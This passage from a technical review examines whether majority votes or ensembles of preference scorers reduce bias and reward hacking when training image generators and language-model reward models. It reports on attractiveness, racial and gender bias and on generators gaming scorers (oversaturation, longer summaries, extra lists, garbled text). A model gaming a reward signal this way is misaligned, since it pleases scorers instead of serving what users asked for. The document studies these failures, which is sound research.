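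The edits towards "attractive" may also have made faces younger or added makeup. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, audited the dataset's 202,599 images and found that its "Attractive" label reflects gendered norms. Youth, makeup and jewellery tend to appear together in the data, as do ageing, facial hair and formal clothes.

Unedited photographs avoid that problem. Mannering and colleagues used them mainly to test HPSv3, the only one of the five preference scorers that had trained on real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces that people had rated from 1 to 5. In a regression that drops weaker predictors as a penalty rises, attractiveness lasted until the penalty reached 0.63. Wearing a hat, the attribute that lasted second longest, dropped out at 0.25.

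These correlations alone don't prove that the scorers are wrong. If users prefer attractive faces, a scorer that predicts their choices should give those faces higher scores. The scorer is clearly wrong if it still does so when the user has asked for something else.

### Generated faces that ignore the prompt

Mannering and colleagues tested this with ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise an image's score and leaves the generator unchanged. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and the scorer HPSv2.1. After 20 steps, the average attractiveness of the faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. The HPSv2.1 scores also rose, even though the faces matched the prompt less well.

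These measurements come from a network trained on human attractiveness labels. It classified 81% of validation faces correctly, so the values are rough, but the change for PixArt-α is large.

In a smaller test with 300 images and three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Fine-tuning had similar effects. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore, and both models produced more attractive faces as training went on.

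All these experiments used a single scorer's gradient, which pushes the generator harder than DPO's win-or-lose labels do. The same bias in those labels would push the generator in the same direction, but probably more slowly.

### What would a vote do with the attractiveness bias?

Mannering and colleagues didn't combine the scorers' votes, so the effect of voting has to be inferred. If scores and edit strengths followed a joint normal distribution, a scorer with correlation $r$ would prefer the more attractive of two edited faces with probability

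$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

This gives the more attractive face a win rate of 74% under HPSv2.1, 72% under PickScore, 67% under HPSv3 and 66% under MPS. If these four voted as a panel, with votes independent apart from this shared bias and ties broken by coin flip, the more attractive face would win 78% of pairs, more than under any of the four alone.

Two of the four scorers on BalancedDPO's panel, PickScore and HPS, are affected, assuming that its version of HPS behaves like HPSv2.1. If the other two, CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics, were neutral, the more attractive face would win the vote on 67% of pairs. That is less than with PickScore or HPS alone, but more than the 62% from choosing one of the four scorers at random for each pair.

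Adding HPSv3 as a fifth scorer would raise the figure from 67% to 73%, while a neutral fifth scorer would leave it at 67%. The choice of scorers therefore matters more than their number. If the affected scorers also tended to favour the same faces for other reasons, their votes would amplify the bias less.

CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics may not be neutral, however. In the editing test, CLIP gave lower scores to faces with more makeup and lipstick, while PickScore gave higher scores to faces with more lipstick, so CLIP might sometimes vote against the bias. LAION-Aesthetics might vote with it, since it gave higher scores to faces with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and lower scores to faces with moustaches. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset of about 1.2 billion images that LAION had selected with this scorer. The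 selection disproportionately kept images with captions mentioning women and removed those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. Three of BalancedDPO's four scorers might therefore vote the same way on a pair that differs in how feminine a face looks.

### Deliberately ugly images

Some prompts ask for blur, clashing colours or an unhappy face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether scorers respect such requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike. Each image generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten one. The scorers then had to choose the image that better matched the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with people's, supplied the correct answers.

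| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (original version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The correct answer was almost always the uglier image, so the test mainly measures how strongly a scorer penalizes ugliness. BLIP and CLIP, which had no preference training, did best, ahead of all the preference scorers, including those built on them. HPSv3, the most accurate of the six main scorers on ordinary preference tests, did worst.

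If the scorers' errors were independent, a majority vote of CLIP, PickScore and the original HPS would be right on 95% of these pairs. Adding ImageReward, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 would more than double the panel's size but lower its accuracy to 91%. Both figures are probably too high, because a shared bias against ugly images would make the scorers fail on the same pairs. LAION-Aesthetics, which wasn't in this test, doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score can't reflect whether the user wants an ugly image.

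Guo and colleagues also edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and gave the scorers captions that specified the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the correct face in only 19% of the anger tests, 32% of the fear tests and 44% of the sadness tests. ImageReward was correct in 55%, 49% and 77%, and HPSv2 in 70%, 64% and 88%. BLIP was correct in 96%, 79% and 95%, so the emotions were clear enough for an older network to recognise.

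The problem also occurs with photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur and generated a clean image of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even though the caption asked for the effect.

DanceFlux is a version of the FLUX generator fine-tuned with two scorers at once, HPSv2.1 for general appeal and CLIP for matching the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ability to show anger was 0.27, compared with 0.51 for the FLUX version tested alongside it. Its score for sadness was also lower (0.36 compared with 0.48), while its score for happiness was higher (0.61 compared with 0.50). CLIP is good at recognising requests for these emotions, but including it evidently wasn't enough to prevent the bias. The training used the scores themselves rather than votes, so a majority vote might have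 given a different result.

### Race and gender

Scorers with different networks can still share racial biases. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the caption was an insult such as "dishonest". PickScore and CLIP showed smaller biases in a consistent direction.

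The same study used ReNO on prompts that didn't specify race, such as "a photo of a doctor". When HPS guided the changes to the starting images, 89.2% of those that had shown a non-White person ended up showing a White one, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder to classify race, so errors in that encoder could have affected the percentages.

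They also found that optimising images for PickScore's score sexualised women more than men. It increased the rate of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men. ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics showed a similar difference with one of the generators.

An earlier benchmark, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), found unequal treatment across a wider set of groups. It compared scores for images of people who had the same occupation or field of study but differed in characteristics such as age, race and gender. A fair scorer should give these images nearly equal scores. PickScore did so for only 31.0% of pairs, ImageReward for 40.9%, HPSv2.1 for 55.0%, CLIP for 57.4% and LAION-Aesthetics for 61.4%. These figures don't show which groups each scorer favours, so two scorers with the same result could have opposite biases, and their votes might then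 partly cancel.

Some evidence suggests that scorers can have opposite biases on skin lightness. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the skin lighter or darker in 210 photographs of real faces without changing the rest of the image. When each scorer picked the best of four versions, HPSv2 tended to choose lighter skin and PickScore darker skin, while LAION-Aesthetics and ImageReward showed no significant tendency. Three of these four scorers use CLIP, so scorers that use the same network don't always share a bias.

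On AI-generated faces, however, LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and HPSv2 all tended to choose darker skin. A panel of these three would have seemed to share a bias, but it largely disappeared on real photographs. Xu attributes the difference to how the generator renders faces. Skin lightness is not the same as race, so these results don't contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues. However, findings from edited or generated faces may not carry over to photographs.

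### Can a better panel solve the problem?

The best defence of voting is that developers can choose scorers with different networks and training data, though the evidence supports varying the data more than the networks. HPSv3 has the attractiveness bias even though it doesn't use CLIP, and HPS and ImageReward share a racial bias despite their different networks. ImageReward's annotators received different instructions, which may have reduced its attractiveness bias. Cai and colleagues changed the mix of people in preference data to control the bias of scorers trained on it, and they propose using scorers with opposite biases to correct a generator. A mixed panel can also moderate HPSv2's preference for bright images, which PickScore doesn't share.

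But a panel chosen to avoid one bias may have another. Adding ImageReward would help counter the attractiveness bias, but it would be a poor choice for countering HPS's preference for White faces. CLIP and BLIP, the scorers that do best on faces and ugly images, were never trained on people's image preferences. CLIP did slightly worse than chance on HPSv3's preference test, so a panel with enough such scorers to outvote the others would avoid some of the raters' biases but also lose much of what the raters know about image quality.

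A developer can also correct the scorers before they vote. Mannering and colleagues adjust a score $S$ according to the predicted attractiveness $A$ of the face:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

They choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\|S-\hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S).$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In a vote, $\beta_1$ has no effect because it is added to both images' scores. The correction therefore changes one image's lead by $\beta_0$ times the difference in attractiveness.

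Mannering and colleagues tested the correction on PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS with faces from five generators. They set its constants on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. The correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. The method doesn't require retraining the scorers, but any bias in the network that predicts attractiveness carries over into the corrected scores. It also shouldn't be used when the prompt asks for an attractive or unattractive face.

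This correction requires someone to have found the bias and built a way to measure it, whereas voting is appealing because it might remove biases nobody has noticed. But a developer can test a panel for a known bias before training anything. With the 16,000 edited faces, for example, it would be enough to record each panel's majority choice on pairs of images and check how often the more attractive face wins.

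## Does agreement remain a good sign when a model is trained to win it?

Agreement among scorers becomes a weaker sign of quality as a generator gets more chances to find images that they overrate. BalancedDPO gives it few chances, because the scorers label a fixed set of pairs once, using images made before training began. Best-of-*n* sampling gives it more, because the generator makes *n* images for a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the scorers rate highest. The mean-rank ensemble does something similar when it picks a winner from 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning usually gives the generator the most chances, because each update makes highly rated kinds of image more common in the next batch, and the search continues from there.

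### How selection concentrates shared errors

Suppose one in 100 of a generator's images has garish colours that three of four scorers reward, so it wins the vote against any image without this flaw. On all other pairs, the panel is right 80% of the time. In a test on random pairs, the flaw decides only 2% of the votes and lowers the panel's measured accuracy from 80% to 78.4%, so the problem is easy to miss.

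If the panel instead picks the best of $n$ images, the winner is flawed whenever at least one of the $n$ is, which has probability $1-0.99^n$. Repeated training on pairs can have the same effect. If each round teaches the generator to reproduce the winners of random pairs, the share of flawed images rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$ in one round, and after $k$ rounds it equals the share from picking the best of $2^k$ images from the original generator.

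| How the image was chosen | Chance that it is flawed |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Winner of a random pair, or one round of training | 2% |
| Best of 16, or four rounds | 15% |
| Best of 64, or six rounds | 47% |
| Best of 256, or eight rounds | 92% |

The vote doesn't reveal the flaw, because a flawed image always gets at least three of the four votes against an unflawed one. To measure the panel's reliability for this purpose, a developer would have to show people the selected images, not random ones. Labelling a fixed set of images once corresponds to a single round. DPO always rewards a larger margin, so it can amplify a flaw more than this example suggests, but it can only learn from flaws already in the images.

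Adding scorers reduces the effect of their individual errors but can increase the effect of the errors they share. Suppose an image's score is the sum of its true quality, an error common to all scorers and an error specific to one scorer, all independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If one scorer picks the best of 64 images, the chosen image's quality is on average 1.35 above the mean, and each error adds 1.35 to its score. If the scores of five scorers are averaged instead, the chosen image's quality rises to 1.58 above the mean and the individual errors add only 0.32 to its score, but the common error adds 1.58.

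### Agreement on a fixed set of pairs

In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) had GPT-4o answer 10,000 open-ended prompts twice each, which produced pairs of good answers that were similar in quality. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, scored the same answer higher in 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On older datasets with clearer differences in quality, reward models agree on about 80% to 90% of pairs.

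Yin and Shi then trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on different sets of labels. They used SimPO, which is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. The table shows the model's win rate averaged over two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Labels | Pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | 42.60 |
| Random | 10,000 | 46.36 |
| Skywork-Reward | 10,000 | 56.40 |
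| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 54.65 |
| Skywork-Reward | about 6,000 | 52.13 |
| ArmoRM | about 6,000 | 51.95 |
| Only pairs on which both agree | about 6,000 | 55.86 |
| Pairs on which both agree, random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 54.62 |

Training on the agreed pairs gives a result nearly 4 points higher than training on the same number of pairs labelled by one judge, but it doesn't beat training on all 10,000 pairs with Skywork-Reward's labels. On the disputed pairs, the two judges' labels are opposites. Adding these pairs with Skywork-Reward's labels to the agreed ones raises the result by 0.5 points, while adding them with ArmoRM's labels lowers it by 1.2, about as much as random labels do. Skywork-Reward's labels on the disputed pairs may therefore contain some information and ArmoRM's none, but Arena-Hard's 500 questions are too few to establish differences this small.

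When three judges had to agree, the data shrank to 4,000 pairs and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 52.2% to 50.8%. When four had to agree, only 3,000 pairs remained and the win rate was 46.7%. Yin and Shi attribute the decline to the loss of data, which seems right, since training on those 3,000 pairs worked almost as well as training on about 6,000 labelled by Skywork-Reward alone (47.2%).

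These results support using agreement to select labels for close pairs. They don't show whether agreement remains reliable when a model is trained to win it, because GPT-4o wrote all the answers and the judges never graded the model being trained.

### Ensembles of language-model reward models

Two studies from 2023 tested panels of language-model scorers under optimisation. Both pooled the scores instead of counting votes.

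Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, let a reward model with seven billion parameters stand in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, changing only the random seed. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They compared three ways to pool the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

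$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the $K$ scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, pooling scores improved the final result by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, however, choosing by the mean score eventually selected worse answers as $n$ grew, while choosing by the lowest score or the penalised mean did not. The lowest score works as long as one reward model does not overrate the answer, whereas a majority vote needs at least half of them to avoid overrating it.

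Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the lowest score or the penalised mean as the reward reduced the decline in quality, but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. When the reward was the mean score and the labels had no added noise, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled during training, so growing disagreement was a useful warning in this setting.

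The experiment favours ensembles because the large model defines what counts as a good answer. If the large model has a bias and the small models learn it, the bias counts as correct. A taste shared by human raters, like the preference for attractive faces, therefore can't show up as an error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found more reason for caution. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate news summaries.

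On ordinary test pairs, these reward models were almost equally accurate. The 25 largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more in how they scored summaries that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher on average than a random summary. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the same picks only 1.68 higher, which is 76% of that gain, while those from the same run gave 89% of it. The 76% figure was almost the same when the model picked the best of two, so the overestimate grew in proportion to the gain.

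Eisenstein and colleagues then pooled five reward models at a time. The table gives win rates against the model without selection, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Scores used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |
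| Median of five, different pretraining runs | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Lowest of five, different pretraining runs | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining run helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. The median is the closest of these methods to a majority vote, because it exceeds a threshold exactly when at least three of the five scores do, but it did slightly worse than the mean. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the panel's errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also ranked ensembles above single reward models on both tasks.

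Ensembles did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on the Reddit task, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model (from 0.1 to 0.01) lowered the average score from the larger reward model, though it should have allowed more improvement. The score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 when one reward model supplied the reward, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when the reward was the mean of five reward models from different pretraining runs.

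The whole panel shared some of the hacks. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the figure was roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble. Three of five is a majority, so a vote would probably have favoured lists too. Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers far from anything in the preference data, and that all the reward models extrapolated to those answers in the same wrong way.

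### Do votes exaggerate tiny differences?

Much recent reinforcement learning for image generators uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and a scorer gives image $i$ a score $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

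Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this division causes reward hacking. Images for the same prompt often get nearly equal scores, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns negligible gaps into large advantages. When the team trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2's scores, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160.

Their remedy replaces each image's score with a win rate, the share of other images in the group that it beats. The vision-language model UnifiedReward-Think compares the images in pairs. They also tested win rates computed from the ordinary scores of a related model, UnifiedReward. In the table, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow their prompts, and the last three columns are average scores from scorers not used in training.

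| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 plus CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise comparisons, win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

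The HPSv2 row shows that agreement can be misleading. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetics score all rose, although the images followed their prompts less well on both tests and the examples were oversaturated. A majority vote among these three scorers would probably have favored the change. Adding CLIP's score to the reward restored prompt-following, but Wang and colleagues still found signs of reward hacking in the images.

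Majority votes also discard the size of each lead, so they can exaggerate tiny differences, as can win rates. If a scorer ranks eight images without ties, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. After GRPO's division, the top image has an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 0.0001. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group than raw scores do, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in variation. Win rates do limit outliers, since with raw scores a single image in a group of eight can get an advantage of up to 2.65.

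Their results also suggest that switching to win rates matters less than the choice of scorer. With UnifiedReward, switching from scores to win rates raised the UniGenBench result by only 0.7 points, although it visibly reduced a drift towards dark images. Switching to pairwise comparisons added another 5.1 points.

The harm from this exaggeration depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise comparisons at random, the UniGenBench result fell by only 1.5 points. A slight but consistent bias is more dangerous, because it can decide every near-tie in the same direction.

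With several scorers, disagreement could reduce the exaggeration. If the scorers split evenly on nearly identical images, each image gets close to 50% of the votes, as it should when there is little to learn. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would enlarge the small differences that remain. To keep updates small when the scorers disagree, a developer would have to drop this division or count narrow leads as ties.

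### Reinforcement learning with several image scorers

Developers who combine image scorers in reinforcement learning usually add up scores or advantages. *Flow-Factory* (2026), a software framework for this kind of training, offers weighted sums and separate normalisation of each reward, but developers would have to add majority voting themselves.

*POCA* (2026), a method for images that contain written text, comes closer to an agreement rule. Like CaPO, it learns only from images on the upper and lower frontiers, and it gives the rest of the group an advantage of zero. A single biased scorer can therefore still put an image among the possible winners, as in CaPO.

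In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro using either HPS, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, or both as the reward. HPS alone led to oversaturated images, and the detector alone led to simple scenes centred on the objects. Combining them gave steadier improvements but did not remove the oversaturation. Every version also produced duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and objects that merged into one another.

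To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such defects. ImageReward preferred the defect-free image in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53% and the aesthetics score in 42%, with ties counting as half. If these three erred independently, their majority would be right on about 56% of the pairs, well below ImageReward alone. None of the eight existing scorers tested did better than ImageReward.

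Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to detect unrealistic defects in images. It was right on 80% of the pairs. On the WISE benchmark, which rates realism from 0 to 1, training with HPS and the detector gave a score of 0.48, while T2I-R1, an existing method with four rewards, scored 0.49. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector raised realism to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.60 to 0.52. A scorer aimed at the fault the others missed thus improved realism more than a broader panel did. Even the generator trained with HPS alone was more realistic than the untuned one (0.45 against 0.36), so hacking and real improvement can occur together.

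Other scorers do detect some hacks. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while the scores from two preference scorers, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. But the score from a fourth scorer, ICT, rose by 6.2%, so a vote based on these averages would have tied.

Ba and colleagues propose measuring how often all the scorers rate a trained model's image above the original model's, and how often they all rate it below. With their training method, 17.1% of images improved on all four scorers. This measure excludes gains that don't appear on every scorer, but it counts a hack as progress if it raises all four scores. Their method supplements agreement with GPT-4o, which checks the images for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, training drops the scorer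 responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

Penalizing the generator for moving away from the original model may only delay reward hacking. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), runs with and without such a penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar scores, and the penalty mainly slowed training. Coste and colleagues had a more encouraging result, in which a small penalty combined with a cautious ensemble was enough to prevent it.

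Larger panels can still miss visible faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training that rewarded general preference, faithfulness to the prompt and respect for its constraints. An audit of 205 failures by the best model from that stage found two recurring hacks, adding garbled or unrequested text and replacing requested art styles with cinematic photographs. The researchers then added a separate reward against these faults, which they could design only after finding the faults in the images.
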